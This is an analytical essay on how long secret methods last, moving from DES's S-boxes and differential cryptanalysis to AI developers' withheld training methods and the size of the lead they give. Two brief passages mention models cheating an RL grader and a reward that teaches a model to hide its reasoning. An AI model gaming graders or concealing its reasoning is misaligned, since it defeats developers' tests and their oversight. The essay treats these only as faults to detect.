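IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key to scramble a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four.

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker tries to recover the key by getting the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then studying how that difference changes from round to round. The key affects both messages equally just before they enter an S-box, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some differences also pass through an S-box in a predictable way. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) gives an example in which 32 pairs of inputs share a certain difference and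 8 of them produce the same output difference. Only 2 would if the pairs were spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences. An attacker who finds a likely chain of differences through most of the rounds can use it to deduce parts of the key.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, writes that the team knew this technique by 1974, called it the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to resist it. As a result, the attack on DES needs about 2^47 chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. IBM published the S-boxes but not the reasons behind them. The designers kept those reasons secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. Explaining them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Many people suspected that the silence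 concealed a deliberate weakness.

Bert den Boer used some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis in 1988 to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Adi Shamir, who had been working on the technique with Eli Biham since the previous year, demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The fullest account is their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993).

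The technique therefore stayed out of the open literature for 16 years, or 14 if we count only until Biham and Shamir began their work. The period when only one group knew it may have been much shorter. The NSA may have known the attack before IBM did, in which case IBM's team had rediscovered a secret method. Nobody has said publicly whether other governments' codebreakers also knew it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret almost five times as long as Cocks's method, though in both cases few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s. Businesses had an obvious need to exchange keys, and Diffie and Hellman told everyone exactly what kind of function to look for. Nobody had posed a problem that called for differential cryptanalysis. IBM had also hardened DES, the cipher most researchers studied, so a half-formed version of the attack would have achieved little against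 it. FEAL was weaker, and the first ideas behind the attack appeared in public about a year after NTT proposed that cipher.

A third case suggests that it matters whether other researchers know the question. In 1984 Shamir asked for a system in which a person's name or address serves as the public key. Cocks lists an unsuccessful attempt in 1987 and a scheme in 1991 that required heavy computation. He found a practical solution in 1998 and published it in 2001, the same year Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a different one. The problem took 14 years to solve, but Cocks was ahead for three years at most because the problem was public.

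The difference between 16 years and 3.4 could also be luck. If rivals find both methods at the same constant rate, the chance that one secret lasts at least k times as long as the other is 2/(1 + k), which is 35% for the ratio here, k = 4.7. Two cases can show that long exclusive periods occur, but they are weak evidence of how common such periods are, especially since people remember these two for being remarkable.

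### Google's million-token models

The best-known candidate for a long-secret AI method is Google's way of handling long texts. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens, up from a maximum of 32,000 in its earlier models. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a window 31 times as long requires almost a thousand times as many comparisons.

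Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?* (2024), published by Google, attributes the jump to "a series of deep learning innovations" without naming any of them. Team members said that they had originally aimed for 128,000 tokens, that one breakthrough led to another, and that they had tested up to 10 million. The article is the best direct evidence that Google had something its rivals lacked.

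Published methods could produce a long window, however. In October 2023 Hao Liu and colleagues at Berkeley had published ring attention, which spreads a long text over many chips that pass pieces of it around in a circle. Two days before Google's announcement, the Berkeley group posted a paper on a small open model with a million-token window. Google also had an enormous supply of chips. One of its researchers told Gartenberg that 10 million tokens came close to the thermal limit of those chips, which suggests Google achieved much of the length with hardware.

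| Model | Date | Context window | Months after Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google, limited preview) | February 2024 | 1 million tokens | – |
| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | January 2025 | 4 million | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 10 million | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 million | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, beta) | August 2025 | 1 million | 18 |

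Even these gaps may overstate how far behind the others were. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude 3 could handle a million tokens in March 2024, a few weeks after Google's announcement, but that Anthropic limited customers to 200,000. Anthropic's engineers later argued that managing the available context well mattered more than enlarging it.

A model with a large window may also be unable to use what is in it. Developers often test this by hiding one fact, the needle, in a long text. Chroma, a company that makes a search database, points out that such tests are much simpler than real tasks. In a harder test, MRCR v2, eight requests in the same format are hidden in the text, each with its answer, and the model has to give the answer to a particular one.

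| Model | Score on eight-needle MRCR v2 near 1 million tokens | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4% | Google |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | Context Arena (independent) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | OpenAI |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from an OpenAI table reproduced in CodingFleet's *Context window lie*, and the others come from *Long Context Benchmarks*. The testers used different settings, which can change the results a lot. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 32.2%, less than half of what Anthropic reported for the model before it. On another version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.7 and the next-best model 55.5, according to a January 2026 table in Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR*.

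Still, Google has no clear lead in accuracy at a million tokens. Anthropic went from 18.5% to 76% in about five months, and by 21 October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was first with 98.1%, according to AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026). If a big lead on this test proved that its holder had a secret method, Anthropic and Meta would have had one too.

*Google seemingly solved efficient attention*, a forum post that its author labels speculative, compares models' prices with how well they find facts in long texts. Google's models did far better for the money than nearly all others, and Gemini 3 Flash cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.5. The author concludes that Google has probably found a form of attention whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, and has kept it secret.

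Other explanations fit too. Google could be using published techniques well. In its open-weight model Gemma 3, five layers have attention limited to the last 1,024 tokens for every layer whose attention covers the whole text, which saves most of the memory that attention needs. A commenter on the post objected that Gemma 3 does badly on these tests, but it is also much smaller than Gemini. Google may also be charging less than its costs. According to the post, Google's engineers credit reinforcement learning for Gemini 3 Flash's performance.

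*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* disputes that any published alternative has solved the problem of how much compute attention needs. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example, still uses a lightweight scoring step that compares every token with all earlier ones. Published methods may therefore be too weak to explain Google's prices, which leaves open the possibility of a secret one. Google's hardware could also explain the prices. In the comments on *Debunking claims about subquadratic*, one reader suggests that a method that has to run directly on the chip is more practical for a company that designs its own chips, as Google does. In that case, a rival could rediscover the method and still be unable to use it cheaply.

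On The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"* in 2025, the host, Nathan Labenz, suggested to Jack Rae, a technical lead on Gemini, that long context was mainly a matter of scale and training data that rewards a model for using the whole text. He asked Rae to correct him if he was oversimplifying. Rae called Google's earlier work "a breakthrough in long context" but didn't say what the breakthrough was.

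If Google had a secret way to reach a million-token context, rivals needed at most 11 months to offer the same length. A way to do it cheaply could have stayed secret longer, but nobody outside Google has confirmed that one exists.

### Choosing the training data

The choice of training data should be easier to keep secret. It involves hundreds of decisions, such as which web pages to remove, how to recognise the good ones, and what share of the text should be mathematics. A rival can't copy these decisions by examining the finished model.

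The evidence that developers differ in this way is indirect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimated how efficiently each developer turns computation into test scores, and listed high-quality datasets among the possible causes of the differences. It estimated that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text that resembles textbooks, an idea it published in June 2023, but it kept the datasets private. Textbook-like text may also resemble the questions in a knowledge test, in which case the scores exaggerate the models' general ability.

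The estimate also can't show how long any secret lasted. It gives each developer a single average effect for October 2022 to March 2025, so a developer with one trick that nobody else found for two and a half years would look the same as one with ten that each stayed secret for three months.

Open researchers have caught up quickly with at least some data recipes. In June 2024 a large group of academics and companies released DataComp-LM, a project that compared many ways to filter web text. The group's 7-billion-weight model scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released two months earlier, scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The group found a good recipe without Meta's by testing filters on small models. This gives some support to Redwood Research's doubt that secret data mixtures matter much. Closed developers may have better recipes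 than Meta's, but outsiders cannot test that.

Some details of training data are public. Meta disclosed in July 2024 that the training text for its Llama 3 models was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train new general-purpose models, but the official template covers broad types of data and main sources, so a company can complete it without revealing its filters. As of 2026, data recipes therefore remain the most plausible long-lasting secrets in AI, though this conclusion rests more on a lack of contrary evidence than on proof that they last.

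### Practice tasks and rewards

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a set of practice tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a program that grades the results. One environment might be a copy of an online shop in which the model has to return an order, and another might be a faulty program with tests that a repair has to pass. Developers reveal little about the environments they use, and a customer who sees that a model is good at spreadsheets cannot tell which exercises it was trained on.

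Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that pre-training pushes models towards the same understanding of the world, but that models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning do not all converge. His team had worked separately on abilities he didn't think would arise by themselves. If he is right, rivals won't find a developer's reward recipes just by following the same general path. But models can also differ because their developers have different goals. A model may be worse at spreadsheets because its developer never tried to make it good at them, rather than because the developer lacked a secret method.

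The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Developers would be unlikely to pay that much for something they could easily make themselves. But a growing number of start-ups sell environments, and a supplier with several customers can carry ideas from one to another even if its contracts forbid it to resell the tasks. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, opened a public library of environments in August 2025. Some reward designs are also public, such as DeepSeek's verifier for mathematical proofs.

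Environments also become less useful as a model masters their tasks, so a developer has to keep making harder ones. A stolen or rediscovered set of tasks soon loses its value for the same reason. Any lasting advantage would come from knowing how to produce good tasks quickly and stop models from cheating the grader. By late 2026 no developer had published enough about this for outsiders to compare developers' skill.

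### AI methods disclosed late

We can measure how long a method stayed secret only if it is later disclosed, and few AI cases qualify. The clearest is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions start the next round. Google announced it in May 2025 and revealed that a scheduling rule it had found had been running in the company's data centres for over a year. The rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. Rivals knew part of the idea because Google had published a forerunner, FunSearch, in December 2023, but they had no way to notice the gain itself. Within weeks of the announcement, an outside programmer had released an open imitation of AlphaEvolve.

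In June 2025, a US judge's ruling in a copyright suit revealed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages for training. Anthropic had hired a former Google Books executive for this work in February 2024, so the project stayed out of public view for up to 16 months. DeepSeek took about eight months to disclose the unusual clipping limit it had used for R1.

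These periods run only until the public learned of each method. A rival may have had the same method earlier and said nothing, and AlphaEvolve's general approach may well have occurred to others. The periods are also much shorter than those in the cryptographic cases, partly because so little time has passed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a trick that a rival developer discovered the following year could have stayed secret for at most about four years by late 2026. If a developer now has a method that will stay secret for a decade, nobody outside can know that yet.

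A commenter in the forum discussion of Google's attention method could not think of any case in which a laboratory's lead had rested on an entirely secret algorithm. To the commenter, leads seemed to come from getting the methods in public papers to work properly. No public case clearly contradicts this, but if a laboratory had kept such an algorithm secret, there would be no public case to find.

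### What long-lived secrets have in common

| Case | What outsiders could see | Who knew | First announcement | Time until outsiders had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocks's encryption method | Nothing | Some GCHQ staff, allied agencies | None before rediscovery | 3.4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The S-boxes, without the reasons for them | IBM's designers, the NSA | None before rediscovery | 16 years |
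| Million-token context | The window and its price | Unknown | At launch | 11 months or less |
| AlphaEvolve | Nothing | Unknown | After more than a year of internal use | Unknown |

Rediscovery took longest when the inventors did not reveal that a method existed. GCHQ did not tell outsiders that encryption without a shared key was possible, and IBM and the NSA did not disclose that a powerful new attack existed. Google, by contrast, advertised its million-token context window on the first day, so every competitor knew what customers would soon expect.

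A method can leave traces in a product and still stay secret if outsiders don't know what the traces mean. Anyone could inspect the S-boxes in DES from the start. According to Coppersmith, researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from them. They still did not publish the attack that the rules were meant to defeat. An AI model's weights may similarly contain signs of a training trick that nobody recognises.

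A method known to many people is harder to keep secret mainly when those people are free to talk about it or take it to another employer. Coppersmith names ten members of the IBM team and several consultants, yet the technique stayed out of the literature. GCHQ's employees worked under secrecy laws and could expect no public credit. Even so, academics had heard rumours for years and kept asking Cocks about them. AI developers rely on far larger teams, whose members often move to competitors, so a method known to a whole research department is unlikely to stay secret as long.

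Each of the cryptographic methods can be described in a paragraph, and they stayed secret because hardly anyone was looking for them. These cases therefore don't support the idea that complicated methods stay secret longest. In AI, the details missing from the R1 paper delayed followers by about eight weeks, and tacit knowledge can add to such delays. A long recipe protects its owner for years only if rivals can't find a different one that works about as well, and DataComp-LM suggests that they often can with training data.

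The AI methods most likely to stay secret for years are those that save a company money internally, such as better data filters, ways to keep a long training run stable, or scheduling rules like AlphaEvolve's. The company can benefit from them without revealing a new ability. GCHQ's experience is a warning that a method can also stay secret without benefiting its developer, since Cocks's method stayed secret partly because the agency never used it.

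## How large a lead withheld methods give and what it is worth

A large AI developer withholds many methods at once, and its lead over a rival depends on all of them together. Even if rivals find most of these methods within months, the developer can stay ahead by discovering new ones just as fast.

### A steady stream of secrets

Suppose better methods multiply a developer's training efficiency by G each year, and a rival gets each method t years later and develops none of its own. After T years the developer's efficiency has grown by G^T and the rival's by G^(T − t), so the developer's lead in effective compute is G^t. With G = 3, a 4-month delay gives a lead of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4 times, and a 12-month delay gives a lead of 3 times. The lead stays constant as long as the developer keeps finding new methods at this rate, even though each one stays secret for only t years.

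Estimates of G vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates G at about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale of ability and gets a central estimate of about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives its author's best guess as about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

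| Yearly gain G | Basis | Lead with a 4-month delay | Lead with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.7 times | 50 times |

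MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is the rate that matters to a developer trying to catch up. A commenter on the forum copy of the post objected that the result depends mostly on two or three models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

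All these figures probably overstate what secret methods contribute, because G also includes published ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computation) to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Google researchers published the transformer, and DeepMind published the new balance. If published methods account for half of all progress, measured in orders of magnitude, a 4-month delay at G = 10 gives a lead of 1.5 times instead of 2.2.

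Using these estimates to value secrets is also circular. The Epoch AI essay concedes that one of its author's own papers assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

However, a smooth stream leaves out the occasional very large secret. The essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. At G = 10, a company that alone has such a method is ahead by a year of ordinary progress for as long as its exclusive period lasts.

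A rival can also make up for worse methods with more chips, and at G = 10 and a 4-month delay it needs 2.2 times as many as the leader. With the same number of chips, it trails by less than four months in ability, because its hardware keeps growing while it waits for the methods. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate and G = 10, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, and the rival reaches the leader's present level in about 2.4 months.

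### Short-lived and long-lived secrets

Some methods stay secret longer than others. Suppose a developer finds ten methods a year, of which eight stay exclusive for six months on average and the other two for five years.

| Kind of secret | Found per year | Average life | Held at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 8 | 6 months | 4 |
| Long-lived | 2 | 5 years | 10 |
| All | 10 | 1.4 years | 14 |

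A secret lasts 1.4 years on average, and 10 of the 14 secrets the developer holds at any moment (71%) are long-lived. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about what they see. Someone who follows each new method finds that four out of five soon reach a rival, while an employee who looks through the company's current secrets finds mostly old ones that nobody outside has matched.

In the formula G^t, t is the mean life of a secret, which depends heavily on the few long-lived ones. If each method multiplies efficiency by 1.2, the 14 secrets together give a lead of 12.8 times. If all secrets lasted six months, the developer would be expected to hold only five, for a lead of 2.5 times.

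The long-lived secrets may be worth less, however, because rivals search hardest for the valuable methods. If each long-lived secret gives a gain of 1.05 times and each short-lived one gives 1.5 times, the ten long-lived secrets together give a gain of only 1.6 times, while the four short-lived ones give 5.1 times.

A stock of old secrets also takes years to build up. If every method lasted exactly its average life, a developer that started two years ago would hold four of each kind. The developer can lose the whole stock at once, because a thief or a departing research director can take dozens of methods on the same day, while rivals rediscover them one by one. Better security is worth most for the long-lived methods, as the formula 1/(r + l) implies.

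### The MIT study of company advantages

The most careful attempt to measure such advantages is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Then they fitted this equation:

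ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on the period of release, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν, the "secret sauce", depends only on the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

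Dividing a developer's ν by β gives its advantage in orders of magnitude of compute. Nvidia's ν is 1.41 and β is 0.79, so a typical small developer would need about 61 times as much compute as Nvidia (10^(1.41/0.79)) to get the same result.

Differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in scores, and training compute explained 32%. Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for company and release date. A company with good methods evidently does not get their full benefit in every model.

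Mertens and colleagues also asked what had driven progress in frontier models and in small ones. For frontier models, they compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For small models, they compared the smallest from the main developers that scored at least 15% after correction for guessing, which were Google's Flan UL2 in the first period and Nvidia's Minitron 4B in the last.

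| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models | Smallest models reaching 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute grew almost 5,000-fold among frontier models and accounts for more than the whole improvement in their performance. It explained 77% of the first frontier model's performance and 88% of the last one's, which the paper summarises as 80–90%. Among low-compute models, compute fell 50-fold while the score stayed about the same, and company advantages contributed as much to this as shared progress did. On this evidence, a developer needs more chips as well as secret methods to hold the overall lead. Its methods mainly let it offer a given level of ability with less compute.

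However, the company effects are a loose measure of withheld methods, because they also include better data, skilled engineering and distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by removing parts of a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The small model looks extraordinarily efficient because its compute figure leaves out the training of the larger model. Nvidia also published the technique, so a large "secret sauce" effect does not have to come from a withheld method.

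The regression's compute term may also include the effects of some secret methods. For example, a private way to keep a very large training run stable would mainly let a developer use more chips productively, and the regression would count the resulting score as an effect of compute.

The estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the standard error is nearly as large, so OpenAI might have no advantage at all. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. These companies don't disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside website's estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If that is too high, they have credited compute with gains that came from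 better methods. When they left out the models with such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and the contribution of compute fell from 2.9 to 1.5, though it was still the largest contribution.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data did not include the computation they use when answering. With the ten excluded models added, including o1, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, when most developers had just begun to train reasoning models. Most of the analysis also relies on one test. When the analysis was repeated with difficult mathematics problems, company advantages played a somewhat larger part.

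Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. The company effects can't establish this, because they are averages over the whole period and don't show how long any one secret lasted.

### How far behind open models are

Anyone can test models with open weights, so researchers can measure how far these models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

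Epoch AI thinks this may understate the gap. Open models do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train them on, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* supports the point about private tests. Using 17 benchmarks, it measured how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. Few of the benchmarks cover every important model, though, and some companies that host open models run them badly, which could exaggerate the gap.

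Two later comparisons also give different figures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a computer-security version of Epoch AI's index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

| Comparison | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
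| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry, computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |

None of these lags measures how long a method stays exclusive on average. Open developers learn methods from papers, former employees, distillation and their own experiments, and the lag combines all of these routes. It also depends on chips. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the training compute (Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative). Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have had every important method much sooner and taken longer to catch up because it had fewer chips. It may also have saved time by distilling, in which case it would have needed longer than six months to find everything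 by itself.

A leading developer usually worries most about other closed companies. In late April 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on Epoch AI's index. That is half the average gap between open and closed models, and small enough for the uncertainty ranges to overlap. None of the four companies publishes its methods in full, so they must either have discovered or obtained much of what the others knew, or have used different methods that worked about as well.

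### What a few months can buy

A developer that wants to use its lead for safety can test a new model for longer before releasing it and let defenders use it first. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in computer security, defenders have about half a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before anyone can download an open model with a similar ability. They can use that time to find and fix software flaws, provided that the closed developer gives them access and software owners install the fixes.

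A lead could also help with coordination. A company that is six months ahead can offer to slow down with less fear that a rival will overtake it. But its rivals may not believe the offer, since they can't see the methods it claims to have or check whether it has stopped improving them.

The developer doesn't know how long its lead will last, which limits how much of that time it can safely use for extra tests. Suppose that the average lead is six months and that a rival without the method is equally likely to find it in any month. If the developer spends three months on extra tests, there is a 39% chance that a rival will have the method before the tests are finished. To keep this risk below 20%, the developer can test for only about 1.3 months. Losing the lead matters most for safety if the rival is less careful. If the rival would run similar tests, the developer gives up some revenue but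 the public loses little.

### Misjudging the competition

A developer also has to know it has a lead to use it. OpenAI's employees reportedly misjudged their lead when the company released o1. A company that thinks its competitors "have it already" sees no reason to delay a release for more tests.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two such mistakes from the nuclear age. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would have one first, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest. In June 1961, a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

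Secrecy helped both beliefs persist. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, so few people learned that the "missile gap" did not exist. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944 after hearing that there was no German programme to deter, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling his colleagues why. AI companies that hide their progress from each other may likewise overestimate their rivals' progress and hurry.

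Readers of the essay objected that Belfield had built his lesson on two selected cases. He had himself mentioned an opposite mistake, an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build its first bomb. The Soviets took four years after the war. Another reader thought the atomic scientists had been right to act on their fear, given what a German bomb would have meant. Belfield replied that he had offered a warning, not a claim about which mistake is more common. A developer that underestimates its rivals is also in danger, because it may plan a year of safety work when its lead will last only three months.

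Better information would reduce both errors. Belfield suggests tracking where rivals' chips are and whether their top researchers have stopped publishing. Such signs can show that a company is working hard on something, but they rarely show whether it has succeeded.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

Withholding a method keeps outsiders from examining it for faults. DeepSeek had published GRPO, so *DAPO* could identify and correct flaws in it within weeks. Faults that affect safety, such as a reward that teaches a model to hide its reasoning, are harder to notice from a product. The developer's staff may find them, but they have less time than outsiders and more reason to approve the model. If a company withholds a technique that makes models safer, its rivals may build more dangerous systems than they would have with it.

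Secrecy also makes it hard to know how large a developer's lead is. Epoch AI points out that too little information about post-training compute is public to reliably estimate how fast post-training methods improve. A government that wants to know whether a company could spend another three months on tests without losing its lead has to trust the company's answer or demand access to its records.

A company can show its methods to outside inspectors in confidence instead of publishing them. This keeps most of the commercial advantage, but the inspectors may leak the methods, and other researchers still can't check the inspectors' conclusions.

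### When AI does the research

Developers already use AI models for part of their research. If the models take over most of it, the leader could accumulate secret methods much faster, which would raise G in the formula G^t. But rivals with similar models could also find the same methods sooner, which would lower t.

| Case | Yearly gain G | Rival's delay | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present best guess | 10 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
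| Only the leader speeds up | 100 | 4 months | 4.6 times |
| Both speed up | 100 | 2 months | 2.2 times |
| Extreme acceleration by the leader | 100,000 | 4 months | 46 times |

If AI doubles everyone's pace of discovery, measured in orders of magnitude per year, and halves the rival's delay, the lead in effective compute stays the same. The size of the lead therefore depends on who can use the best AI research models. Developers that all rent the same model could often duplicate each other's discoveries, as the two quantum-cryptography teams did. A developer that keeps its best research model to itself may find methods faster than its rivals can rediscover them, in which case the delay also grows.

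How far the process could accelerate depends on what economists call the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done on AI methods multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then progress speeds up on its own when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to the Epoch AI essay, several of them assumed a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and assuming a tenfold gain would raise them considerably. The essay still considers a runaway acceleration unlikely, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year at about 15%.

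His main reason is that researchers need computation to find out what works. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold in small experiments and 26-fold in experiments with 30 times as much computation, so someone who ran only the small ones would have badly underestimated it. Other ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. Automated researchers might propose thousands of new methods a week, but their company would still have to test the promising ones on expensive chips. If that remains true, automated research would mostly increase the lead of companies that already have the most hardware, and several large companies could still rediscover each other's methods. Improving data may require fewer such tests. The essay attributes much of recent progress to data, including text written by AI models, and leaves open whether a company could speed up its progress a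 great deal just by having its models produce better practice tasks.
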